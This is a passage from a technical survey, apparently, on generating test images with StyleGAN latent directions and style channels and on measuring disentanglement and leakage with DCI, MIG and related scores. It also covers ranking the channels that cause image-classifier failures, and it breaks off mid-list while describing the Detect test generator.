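Truncation improves image quality but makes rare features rarer, and those features may be the ones that cause failures. Suppose a feature is normally distributed along some latent direction, and a face counts as extreme if it lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. Without truncation, about 2.3% of faces are extreme. At $\psi = 0.7$, a face is extreme only if its code was more than $2/0.7 \approx 2.86$ standard deviations above the mean before truncation, which is true of about 0.2% of codes.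 A later section describes an experiment on how truncation affects testing.

### Fitting a direction to labelled faces

Besides knowing which layers to change, a tester needs to know which direction to move the latent code. The most direct way to find that direction is to label generated images. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach as InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They assumed that, for any yes-or-no feature, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates the latent codes of faces with the feature from those of faces without it. The unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the boundary is then the direction that changes the feature, and the feature's score should grow in proportion to $n^\top z$.

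To find the boundary for glasses, they generated 500,000 faces and scored each one with a network trained to recognise facial features. They kept the codes of only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scoring network was unreliable on ambiguous ones. They then fitted a linear classifier to 70% of these codes to get the boundary. In PGGAN, an older generator with no mapping network, such boundaries correctly classified at least 95.6% of the held-out clear cases for each of the five features tested. On the remaining 480,000 faces, which included the ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Mistakes in the scoring network's labels may explain part of that drop.

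The method requires a scoring network for every feature, so it cannot find a feature that nobody has named. The researchers also used the same network to label the faces and to check the edits. If the network misclassifies dark eye shadow as glasses, the direction for glasses may add eye shadow, and the edit will still pass the check.

### Correcting correlated directions

Directions fitted in this way can overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. In PGGAN, the cosine between the glasses and age directions was 0.38, close to the correlation of 0.35 between the glasses and age scores across the generated faces.

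Shen's team corrected the overlap by projection. Let $g$ be the unit vector for glasses and $a$ the unit vector for age, with a cosine of $g^\top a = 0.4$. A step of length 1 along $g$ also moves the code 0.4 along $a$, so the tester subtracts that part:

$$g' = g - 0.4\,a.$$

The new vector has no component along age, because $g'^\top a = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. Its squared length is $1 - 2(0.4)^2 + (0.4)^2 = 0.84$, so its length is about 0.92. It still points mostly towards glasses, about 24 degrees from the original direction. Adding $g'$ raises the glasses score 84% as much as adding $g$, since $g'^\top g = 0.84$. To get the full effect, the tester multiplies $g'$ by $1/0.84 \approx 1.19$, which makes the step about 9% longer than the original.

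If both scores are linear in the code, this removes the change in the age score completely. It does not remove the change in features for which the tester has no vector, such as gender. In the same generator, the gender direction had a cosine of 0.52 with glasses and 0.49 with age. These values imply that after a tester subtracts age from glasses, the corrected direction still has a cosine of about 0.36 with gender. The tester can also subtract gender by removing the projection onto the plane spanned by the age and gender vectors. Shen's team did this and added glasses to a face while largely preserving its age and gender. In one such edit, however, the hair blended into the background, which *InterFaceGAN* attributes to the lack of a direction for the background.

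Projection also depends on the straight-line assumption, which is less reliable in $W$. When Shen's team fitted directions in StyleGAN's $W$, the vectors for age and glasses were already almost perpendicular, so projection had almost nothing to subtract. Moving a face towards "old" still added glasses. If the glasses score were linear in $w$, a perpendicular step would leave it unchanged, so the fitted boundary must be wrong about where glasses occur, at least along that path. Perpendicular directions can therefore still change correlated features, and only checking the edited images will reveal this. Projection did reduce the overlap between age and glasses in $Z$, but long moves distorted other features less in $W$.

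Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, argue more generally that flat boundaries are inaccurate. They found codes for real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, using a version of $W$ that allows a different $w$ in each layer. Linear classifiers predicted 40 facial features from these codes with an average accuracy of 83.4%, ranging from 63.5% to 97.9%. Imprecise codes for the photographs could account for some of the errors. They then trained an invertible network to map the codes into a space where flat boundaries fit better, which raised the average to 91.6%. In the original space, turning a man into a woman also added makeup and lipstick, and the reverse edit added a beard. Edits in the new space separated these features better, but the method needs labels for every feature it separates.

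### Directions without labels

Two methods find directions without labels, and a person then names the directions. The first, *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020), draws many random codes, computes $w$ for each and applies principal component analysis to the results. The first 20 or so components contain the large changes in viewpoint and geometry, and the first 100 are enough to describe an image's overall appearance.

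GANSpace's components follow the largest variation in $W$, so a single component can change several features. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component turned the head and changed the apparent gender. Limiting the change to the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation. Another component mixed lighting with age and hairstyle, and limiting it to layers 5 to 17 changed the lighting more cleanly. Someone has to find these layer ranges by trial and error. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2022) call this work tedious in *ContraFeat*, and they trained a module to choose the layers automatically. With GANSpace's directions, the module increased the number of features discovered from 9 to about 11 or 12, but the disentanglement score rose only from 0.304 to at most 0.327. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, describe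 GANSpace edits as sometimes highly entangled. They separated features better with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead of those with the most variation.

SeFa, the other method, finds directions from the generator's weights, without generating images. In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) observed that adding $\alpha n$ to any code changes the output of the first affine map, whose weight matrix is $A$, by $\alpha An$. A direction with $An = 0$ cannot change the image, so they looked for unit vectors that maximize $\|An\|^2$. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which take under a second to compute. For StyleGAN, $A$ stacks the affine maps of the layers the tester wants to study. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately principal component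 analysis on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace applies it to the codes.

Both methods favour large changes, which is a disadvantage for testing because a small spurious feature could strongly affect a classifier while barely registering in the generator's weights or codes. For example, SeFa found no direction in PGGAN for glasses, which cover a small part of the face. The closest direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09, while raising the "male" score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. InterFaceGAN's direction, which was fitted with labels, raised the glasses score by 0.24, but it raised the "male" score more, by 0.37.

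These directions also reflect correlations in the training photographs. Härkönen's team found that making a car sportier put it on an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some combinations of features were impossible to produce. For example, the direction for wrinkles aged adults but had no significant effect on children. The directions for makeup and lipstick had little effect on male faces. If a classifier's output doesn't change when a tester applies the lipstick direction to men, the classifier may be robust to lipstick, or the edited images may not contain any lipstick. The tester has to measure the feature in those images before drawing either conclusion.

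### Selecting single style channels

InterFaceGAN and GANSpace change many latent values at once. Wu and colleagues looked for single style channels that each control one feature, and reported that StyleSpace is considerably more disentangled than $W$ (the next section discusses the scores). They attributed the difference to the affine maps, through which one number in $w$ can change every style value in a layer. A style channel scales only one feature map.

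The rotation problem from the previous section is another reason to prefer StyleSpace. It applies to $W$, where the affine maps can undo any rotation of the codes, but not to $S$, because each style value multiplies a different feature map and nonlinear operations follow. The architecture fixes the axes of $S$, although that alone doesn't make them match features that people can name.

To find the channels for grey hair, a tester collects 10 to 30 images of grey-haired people and obtains their style values. For each channel, the tester computes how many standard deviations each example's value lies from the channel's average over all generated images. The channel's relevance score is the absolute value of the mean deviation divided by the spread of the deviations. A channel with a mean deviation of 3 and a spread of 0.5 scores 6, while one with the same mean and a spread of 3 scores 1. A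 high score shows only that the channel is associated with grey hair. Grey-haired people also tend to have wrinkles, so a wrinkle channel could score highly too, and the tester still has to change the channel's value and look at the resulting image to see whether it controls grey hair.

Wu's team checked the 30 top-ranked channels for each of 26 facial features, using 1,000 examples per feature. For 16 features, they found at least one channel that controlled the feature on its own, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did so. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". These terms describe several visible changes at once, so if a test failure were traced to "youth", that label would probably have to be broken down into more specific features.

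The researchers also searched without naming a feature first. They computed which pixels each channel affected and compared these areas with regions such as hair, mouth and ears across 1,000 images. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 consistently affected one region. Separate channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. A tester could use the earring channel to check whether earrings alone affect a gender classifier, a possibility Balakrishnan and colleagues could not rule out. The 3,040 colour-conversion channels affected the whole image, so this search can't assign them to a region.

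Editing a real photograph starts with finding codes that reproduce it. Wu's team got the closest match by searching directly in $S$, but those codes could lie outside the range the generator normally uses, and edits to them looked the least natural. Searching in $W$ produced the most natural edits but the least accurate copies. As a compromise, the team trained an encoder to provide a starting point in $S$ and refined it for only 50 steps. Because reconstruction alone may change the output of the system under test, a tester should run the system on the reconstructed photograph before editing it.

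### What changes with diffusion models

Diffusion models have overtaken GANs in general image generation, but they have no direct equivalent of $W$ or StyleSpace. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, typically running the same network each time. The noise has as many values as the image, or as a compressed version of it, and no mapping network condenses it into a code that controls every layer. A tester can instead look for directions in the network's internal activations, but must also choose the steps at which to apply them. With a text-to-image model, the tester can describe the change in words.

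Describing a change in words gives the feature a name from the start, whereas a style channel has none. However, it limits the search to features that someone has thought of, and the rest of the picture may still change. StyleGAN lets a tester work through thousands of channels one by one and name only those that affect the system under test. It also generates each image in one pass through the network and reproduces an image exactly if the code and noise stay the same. Its main drawback is that each generator discussed here covers only one kind of subject, such as aligned faces, cars or bedrooms, so a tester with a different subject needs to train a new one. These advantages don't establish that StyleGAN has less leakage than a diffusion model. To find out, a tester would have to make the same edit with both and measure what else changed.

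## Measuring whether one latent direction changes one feature

A traversal that seems to change only stroke thickness may also change slant or height too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers look for these unintended changes by computing a disentanglement score for a whole latent space or by measuring the features of images along one direction. The score helps a tester choose between generators, but attributing a failure to a feature also requires measurements along the direction that produced the failure.

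### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, usually abbreviated as DCI. The calculation starts from a set of codes with a known value for every feature. For each feature, the tester trains a regressor to predict the value from the code and records how heavily the prediction relies on each latent dimension. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of dimension $i$ for feature $j$, with $L$ dimensions and $K$ features. Dividing each row by its sum gives the share of a dimension's importance that goes to each feature. The dimension's disentanglement is one minus the entropy of these shares:

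$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i) = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

Because the logarithms have base $K$, $D_i$ is 1 if the dimension helps predict only one feature and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The overall score $D$ averages the $D_i$, weighting each dimension by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with logarithms to base $L$. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) explains that completeness is highest when a single dimension helps predict the feature and lowest when all dimensions matter equally. Informativeness measures how accurately the regressors predict the features.

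For example, take a digit generator in which thick digits are nearly always tall, with these invented importance values:

| Dimension | Thickness | Slant | Height | $D_i$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Dimension 1 divides its importance equally between thickness and height, so its entropy is $\log_3 2 \approx 0.63$ and its disentanglement is 0.37. The overall score is $0.6\times0.37+0.3\times1+0.1\times0\approx0.52$. Each column has shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which gives a completeness of 0.70 for every feature. A tester can use dimension 2 to vary slant, but can't use dimension 1 to vary thickness without also changing height. The overall score doesn't show this difference between dimensions, so the tester has to look at the individual rows.

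### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the $\beta$-TCVAE, proposed a score that doesn't require training a regressor. The mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ measures how much knowing dimension $j$ reduces the uncertainty about feature $k$. If $H(v_k)$ is the feature's entropy and $j^{(k)}$ is the dimension with the most information about it, the mutual information gap (MIG) is

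$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes how to calculate this score from a table of mutual information values. The tester subtracts the second-largest entry in each column from the largest, divides the difference by the feature's entropy, and averages the results. The score lies between 0 and 1.

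Unlike total correlation in the section on VAEs, the gap distinguishes a code with separate numbers for thickness and slant from the same code rotated by 45 degrees. In the rotated code, the two dimensions are equally informative about thickness and equally informative about slant, so the gap is zero for both features.

But the MIG can be high even if one dimension controls several features. Suppose each entry in the table above is the fraction of a feature's entropy that a dimension reveals. Every column then has a gap of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the MIG is 0.80, although moving along dimension 1 makes digits both thicker and taller. Castro and colleagues point out that the MIG measures what Eastwood and Williams call completeness. *FAVAE* (2019), which introduced a VAE for sequences, reports an extreme case in which one dimension captured the information about every feature and the MIG became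 large. Its experiments excluded such models. A tester needs the row-based score more, because attributing a failure means starting with a direction and checking what else it changes.

Comparisons between published MIG scores also depend on how researchers computed the scores. The original version uses random draws from the encoder, whereas *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* uses the encoder's means for 10,000 images and sorts the values of each dimension into 20 bins. Means can be correlated even when draws are not, so the two versions may rank models differently.

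The dSprites scores of 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for the $\beta$-VAE, quoted earlier, come from a different test by Kim and Mnih. The test fixes one feature, varies the others, and finds the latent dimension that changes least. A majority-vote classifier then predicts the fixed feature from that dimension, and the score is its accuracy. This test requires images with chosen feature values, which are easy to make for drawn shapes but not for photographs.

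### What StyleSpace's score of 0.75 means

Wu and colleagues computed DCI scores for StyleGAN2 and believed they were the first to do so for a GAN trained on real photographs. Generated faces have no known feature values, so the team estimated them with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA's labels. They generated 500,000 faces and recorded each one's codes in $Z$, $W$ and $S$. They kept the 31 features for which more than 5% of the faces were classified as positive and more than 5% as negative, which excluded neckties, for example. For each feature, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier outputs and the 2% with the lowest, training the regressors on half of these faces and testing them on the other half.

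| Score | $Z$ | $W$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The paper on the test generator Detect cites the 0.75 for StyleSpace and the 0.54 for $W$. Style values are affine functions of $w$, so they contain no information that $w$ lacks, and the two spaces have nearly the same informativeness. They differ in how they distribute that information among their dimensions.

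StyleSpace's score of 0.75 is an average over channels, not the probability that a channel controls only one feature. With 31 features, a channel that divides its importance equally between two of them scores $1-\log_{31}2\approx0.80$, so a latent space made up entirely of such channels would score higher than StyleSpace even though every channel affects two features. A score of 0.75 could also come from a space in which channels that each control one feature hold three quarters of the total importance and channels that respond equally to all 31 features hold the rest. The average can't distinguish these cases. The next section discusses individual channels in Detect with conflicting labels.

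The score also depends on the classifiers. If the classifier for heavy makeup reacted to lipstick, a channel that changed only lipstick would appear to control two features, which would lower its score. A channel that changed both glasses and the background would count as pure, because none of the classifiers detects backgrounds. Wu's team ran a second comparison with faces generated from a different random $w$ in each layer. These faces looked somewhat less natural, and only 25 features were common enough to use. StyleSpace scored 0.63 on them, although the generator was the same. The team warns against comparing the two sets of scores. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of DCI, adds that the measure of importance strongly affects disentanglement and completeness. Some regressors, such as neural networks, need a separate measure because they lack the built-in one that random forests, for example,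 have.

Moreover, a channel can be important for predicting a feature without controlling it. All 9,088 style values come from the same 512 numbers, so many are correlated. If several correlated channels predict grey hair equally well, a regressor may assign all the importance to one of them, even if a different one turns hair grey.

To test whether a latent channel controls a feature, a tester has to change the channel and examine the new image. Wu and colleagues did this with a measure called Attribute Dependency. They started with faces that lacked a feature, such as grey hair, and edited them until the classifier's output for that feature rose by a set amount. They then recorded how much the outputs for all other features changed, in units of each output's standard deviation. They compared single style channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick.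 The style channels changed other features less on average at every edit strength, and their largest unwanted change was also smaller. InterFaceGAN's grey hair direction added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick direction altered the lightness of the face.

The largest unwanted change is more useful for testing than the average. If an edit shifts one of 30 other features by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged, the average change is only 0.05 standard deviations, but that one shift could explain the failure.

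### A score without known features

Most subjects lack the classifiers that exist for faces. The 2026 proposal by Lang and colleagues, a VAE called bfVAE with an accompanying score, avoids this requirement. The tester moves one latent dimension through up to 1,000 values, decodes an image at each, and computes how much every pixel varies. Averaging over many images and several training runs gives each dimension $k$ a row $A_k$ of pixel responses. The score, called the latent space separation index (LSSI), measures how little these rows overlap:

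$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\big\|\,|A_k|-|A_j|\,\big\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\|A_k\|_1+\|A_j\|_1\big)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same pixel and 0 if they all affect every pixel equally. The factor $c_1$ is the proportion of pixels that respond strongly to at least one dimension, and $c_2$ lowers the score if a few dimensions account for most of the change.

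On two simulated tables of numbers with known factors, bfVAE scored 0.891 and 0.913. It scored only 0.184 on MNIST and 0.116 on CelebA, but these were still the highest scores among the six kinds of VAE tested on each image set. Lang and colleagues report that the index follows the same trend as two established scores on the simulated tables, but the agreement is loose on the smaller table. There, the $\beta$-VAE had the lowest index, 0.366, but scored 0.89 on Kim and Mnih's test, close to FactorVAE's 0.90.

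For images, the index compares pixels, which aren't features in the sense used here. Thickness and slant change many of the same pixels, so a VAE that separated them perfectly could still get a low score. A dimension that changed lipstick and smile together could also score well if no other dimension affected the mouth. The low scores on MNIST and CelebA therefore don't prove that bfVAE mixes features. Its traversals are better evidence. One of them turns a slanted 1 into a 3 while changing slant and curvature. That dimension can't be used to test slant because it also changes the correct answer.

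### Measuring thickness and slant

A program can measure the features of handwritten digits directly. Castro and colleagues used their program to examine InfoGANs, a type of GAN whose training encourages images to carry information about part of the latent code. For each pair of latent dimension and measured feature, they computed the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for the other dimensions.

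Their first InfoGAN was trained on ordinary MNIST digits and had one dimension mainly for slant but none that isolated thickness. For the second model, the researchers added a dimension and trained on equal parts ordinary, artificially thinned and artificially thickened digits. This model learned one dimension for slant and another for thickness, though changing the latter also affected height, as described earlier. The third model was trained on digits with swellings and fractures and had two extra dimensions meant to capture these defects. It failed to separate them, and its MIG was only 0.05. Adding a dimension for a feature therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to represent that feature with it.

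The team checked the second model in two ways. They first inferred codes from test images, then drew 1,000 codes and measured the images generated from them. The two sets of correlations were nearly the same. The second check is the relevant one for test generation, because the tester chooses the code and needs to know what image it will produce. Castro and colleagues caution that such results apply to one trained model and may not hold for another run of the same set-up, so the tester has to repeat the check after retraining.

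The definition of a measurement can also create or hide leakage. An upright box around a leaning digit is wider than one around the same digit standing straight, so width measured this way would seem to change along a direction that changes only slant. Castro's program avoids this error by fitting a parallelogram with slanted sides.

### Human ratings of matched faces

No comparable program exists for faces, so Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings both to find the latent directions and to check the results. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, had annotators rate features such as skin tone, hair length, age and gender, and fitted a direction to the ratings of each feature. They avoided labels from a classifier because any correlations it had learned, such as one between long hair and women, would have carried over into the directions.

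The original hair-length direction also made faces look more masculine as it shortened the hair. Projection, as described for InterFaceGAN, removed this side effect. The skin-tone direction needed almost no correction. The team then used the corrected directions to produce the sets of eight matched faces described earlier, choosing the step sizes by trial and error.

Annotators also rated each of these 8,000 faces five times on each of eight properties, including how fake it looked. The two stages together required about 520,000 ratings, which took ten hours to collect and cost about \$6,200 at 1.2 cents each. For most features, the median spread between annotators was about a tenth of the scale, less than the distance between adjacent levels.

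Hair length was much better balanced across skin tones in the generated faces than in the photographs of parliamentarians. The classifiers had higher error rates for women with short hair than for women with long hair, whatever their skin tone. For men, hair length made almost no difference. But the latent direction for longer hair often also gave men a beard, which may have helped the classifiers recognise them as men and hidden an effect of the hair. The ratings revealed this leakage, which the generator's settings alone would not have shown.

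*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* extended the approach from systems that classify single faces to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. For face recognition systems, annotators also have to check that an edit to pose or lighting has not altered the apparent identity, because that would change the correct answer.

### Long steps and different starting images

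A direction that works over short steps can fail over long ones, a problem known as the distance effect. Shen and colleagues, who named it, found that moving a code along the gender direction changed the face as intended near the boundary between "male" and "female", but far from the boundary the result no longer looked like the same person. They put the threshold at a distance of 5. For a normally distributed code $z$ of 512 numbers and a unit vector $n$, the distance $n^\top z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one random code in a million lies farther out. A program that keeps moving a code until the system under test fails can easily go past this point, and the failure it finds then involves a face that the generator would almost never produce at random.

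This threshold applies to $Z$, where every direction has the same spread. In StyleSpace, the spread differs between channels, so *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) used each channel's standard deviation over 1,000 samples as the unit for single-channel edits.

The generator may also make a smaller change than the tester requests. Castro and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, and it consistently reproduced thicker digits with strokes that were too thin. A tester who read thickness from the input digit or its code would overstate the thickness of the output, so thickness has to be measured in the generated image.

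Artefacts tend to increase towards the extremes of a latent direction. A tester can check for them by fitting a direction for image quality, as Shen and colleagues did after labelling 4,000 poor images by hand. They used the same method as for glasses or age. If the direction under test also lowers quality, the classifier may be reacting to the artefacts.

The starting image also affects which channels a search finds. Yan and colleagues looked for hair channels by computing how strongly each style channel affects the hair region of a generated image. Starting from a black-haired face, they found a channel for black hair but missed the one for red hair. Averaging over many faces revealed more channels. They also found that lipstick responds to a single channel, while eyeglasses require several. A tester of the eyeglasses classifier may therefore have to move a group of channels and measure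 the group's leakage. One channel they linked to "young" changed only wrinkles, not the hair or eyebrows, which also affect apparent age.

An average over starting images can hide such differences. If a direction thickens half of all digits by 2 standard deviations and leaves the other half unchanged, the average change is 1 standard deviation, although no digit changes by that amount. The tester should report the range of changes and the share of starting images on which the direction changes the feature.

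### Correcting for leakage with regression

When a direction changes two features, the tester has to work out how much each contributes to the failures. Suppose one step along a direction adds 1 standard deviation of thickness and 0.3 standard deviations of slant. The digit classifier's error rate rises by 2 percentage points per standard deviation of thickness and by 10 per standard deviation of slant. The step therefore raises the error rate by $2\times1+10\times0.3=5$ points, of which 3 come from slant. A misleading report that attributed the rise to thick strokes could lead an engineer to collect thick, upright digits, which would address only 2 of the 5 points.

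Regression on the measured features can separate the two effects. Let $t$ and $s$ be the measured thickness and slant of each image, and let $e$ be 1 if the classifier misreads the image and 0 otherwise. The tester fits

$$e = \beta_0 + \beta_t\,t + \beta_s\,s + \epsilon.$$

Steps along this one direction can't separate the two features' effects, because they always change slant by 0.3 times the change in thickness. Any coefficients with $\beta_t+0.3\beta_s=5$ fit equally well, including 2 and 10, 5 and 0, or even $-1$ and 20. The tester also needs images in which the features change in a different ratio. Suppose a step along a second direction adds 1 standard deviation of slant and 0.1 of thickness, and the error rate rises by 10.2 points. This gives $0.1\beta_t+\beta_s=10.2$, and only $\beta_t=2$ and $\beta_s=10$ satisfy both equations. In real data, even an imperfect correlation between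 the features makes the estimates less precise. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be without correlation. Balakrishnan's sets of eight faces avoid much of this problem by combining the features in a grid.

Measurement errors can also cause the regression to attribute part of one feature's effect to another. Suppose that thickness is measured exactly, but noise makes up half of the variation in measured slant that is unrelated to thickness. The estimated effect of slant then falls from 10 to 5, and that of thickness rises from 2 to 3.5. Here the regression removes only half of the leakage.

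If the classifier fails only on digits that are both thick and slanted, a statistical model that adds separate effects for thickness and slant will describe neither correctly. Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of an error, and still found that age affected errors differently for males and females. The gap between males and females stayed about the same from young adulthood to middle age but varied among children, teenagers and seniors. They removed children and teenagers both for this reason and to match the adult faces in the benchmark, leaving 5,335 images.

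Balakrishnan and colleagues advise leaving a feature out of the regression if the feature under study influences it. For example, a very thick stroke can fill in the loop of a 6, and this may be how thickness causes errors. If the tester adds "filled loop" to the regression, its coefficient will include part of the effect of thickness, making thickness look less harmful than it is.

Regression cannot correct for a feature that nobody measured. Without measurements of slant, the tester in the example would estimate an effect of 5 points for thickness, and more images from the same direction would only make that wrong estimate more precise. The earrings in the face study are a real example. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend having annotators rate such a feature once someone discovers it, so that the tester can include it in the regression and adjust the directions so that they change it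 less.

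## Finding the latent dimensions that change the system's output

Measuring leakage shows what a latent direction changes in the image, but not whether that change affects the output of the system under test. A full-resolution StyleGAN2 has 9,088 style channels, and measuring the leakage of all of them would waste effort if most barely affect the system's output. Testers can first estimate how sensitive the output is to each channel, then change the most sensitive channels by a larger amount and keep those that shift the output by more than a set threshold. They still have to find out what each of these influential channels changes in the image and whether the output should have changed in response.

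### Ranking channels by gradient

Le Coz and colleagues screened the channels of a StyleGAN2 that generates handwritten digits. For each generated digit, they computed the gradient of the classifier's score for the correct class with respect to every style value. They then averaged these gradients over many digits. If digit $n$ has the code $s^{(n)}$ and the correct class $i_n$, and $C_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, channel $j$ gets the value

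$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, C_{i_n}\big(G(s^{(n)})\big)}{\partial s_j}.$$

Raising the channel tends to lower the score of the correct class if $g_j$ is strongly negative, and lowering the channel tends to do so if $g_j$ is strongly positive. Standard deep learning software computes the gradients for all channels in one backward pass through the classifier and the generator. The method therefore takes little compute, but the tester needs access to the classifier's weights.

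A gradient describes only very small changes, so the researchers tested larger changes after the ranking. They started from the average code of one digit class and moved a single channel in the harmful direction until the correct class's score fell to 0.50. They call the resulting image a corner case, meaning one with the smallest degradation that turns a correct classification into a wrong one.

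The experiment used a version of MNIST with half the images left clean and blur and noise added to the other half. A simple convolutional network trained on these images reached 97% accuracy on the test data. The generator reproduced the corrupted digits closely, with a Fréchet inception distance of 1.63. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

Of the ten highest-ranked channels, three added noise, three deformed the digit's shape, three hid parts of it, and one made the stroke fainter. The researchers chose these descriptions after looking at the edited images. None mentions blur, although they had blurred half of the data. The classifier may have become robust to blur during training, or blur may not have a channel of its own, but the ranking doesn't show which explanation is correct.

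The team also compared the style values of correctly and wrongly classified digits. The distributions differed visibly for the top three channels but not for three randomly chosen ones. This is statistical evidence that the highly ranked channels are related to errors, and it adds to the contrastive evidence from moving one channel at a time.

Some of the corner cases are not failures, however. Moving the average 3 along its influential channels sometimes turned it into an 8, a 1 or a 5. If the edited image really shows an 8, the classifier should no longer label it a 3, but the method counts this change as an error because it keeps the starting digit's label. For the digit 4, the corner cases came from noise or distorted strokes, so the original label is easier to defend.

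Averaging gradients can also hide influential channels. Suppose raising a channel makes strokes thicker, which helps the classifier recognize thin digits but hurts it on thick ones. The positive and negative gradients cancel, so the channel ranks low even though it affects the output for both thin and thick digits. Averaging within each digit class, which the researchers also propose, doesn't solve this because every class contains both. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients would keep such channels in the ranking, but a tester would then have to choose the direction of the change separately for each image.

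The ranking also ignores how much each style channel varies. Moving a channel with a gradient of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10 by one standard deviation changes the score by about 0.1. A channel with a gradient of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5 ranks higher, even though moving it by one standard deviation changes the score by only about 0.025. The score may also level off after a short distance, even if the gradient is steep at first. When looking for corner cases, Le Coz's team had to skip some highly ranked channels because moving them had no effect on the classification.

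The same channels can also help compare classifiers. The researchers measured accuracy on digits at increasing distances from the centre of the correctly classified ones. A classifier trained only on clean images lost accuracy faster than one trained on corrupted images. The digits 3 and 9 were harder to classify than 0 and 7. The researchers recommend using only some of the channels, such as the top 100, to calculate distance, because accuracy did not fall steadily with distance when they used most or all channels. All of these results concern generated digits. Applying the method to a scanned digit requires finding its code first.

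### Searching for planted faults

Nobody knew in advance which features the digit classifier would mishandle, so the experiment can't show how many the ranking missed. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* by training known faults into image classifiers. For example, they labelled photographs so that a network learned to classify a building as a palace under a clear sky and as a castle under a cloudy one. They then generated images with BigGAN, another GAN, and adjusted the activations in its first six layers until the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. They made 200 such tests for each of eight planted faults and counted the images in which the planted feature had visibly changed in the expected direction.

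The proportion depended heavily on the feature. Colour saturation changed in 94% of tests in one direction and 88% in the other, and the sky in 67% and 73%. The side of a mug's handle, which one network relied on, changed in only 15% and 16%. Another network used leaves to tell oranges from lemons. The leaves disappeared in 69% of tests that started from an orange, but appeared in only 11% of those that started from a lemon. The researchers think this is because BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves. The generator's limitations can therefore cause a search to miss a fault.

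Dunn and colleagues labelled the images by hand, which they acknowledge was partly subjective. They compare their percentages with 0%, the figure they give for existing methods. Comparing them with results from a network without the planted fault would be more informative. If BigGAN tends to draw castles under cloudy skies, clouds might appear when a tester turns a palace into a castle, whether or not the classifier uses them.

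The search changes many activations at once, so two images may differ in several ways and a person has to spot the difference that matters. This is easier with a planted fault because the person knows what to look for. For EfficientNet-B4, a highly accurate classifier without planted faults, the search found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes, but the researchers could not explain them by a simple feature such as the sky. They expect networks to rely mainly on features that make no sense to people. If they are right, many real failures can't be attributed to a semantic feature, however well the generator separates its channels.

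### How Detect finds influential channels

Detect, the test generator by Chen and colleagues, changes one style channel at a time, which makes it easier to identify what differs between two images. Its definitions assume that the two images differ in only one feature. The feature is relevant if changing it can change the correct answer, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is spurious if changing it shifts the output by more than a threshold $\tau$.

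Detect's developers take a failure caused by an irrelevant feature to show a lack of robustness, and one caused by a relevant feature to show poor generalisation. An example of poor generalisation is a classifier that still detects glasses after they disappear from a face.

The search starts with a generated face and the classifier's logit $y$, which the classifier converts into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. A positive logit means "glasses" and a negative one means "no glasses". The search uses gradients of the logit because gradients of the probability would make every channel look unimportant on faces that the classifier classifies with high confidence. The probability's gradient equals the logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%.

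Chen's team compared three ways to estimate each channel's sensitivity $\alpha_c$:

- Gradient: one backward pass through the classifier and the generator gives the sensitivities of all channels.
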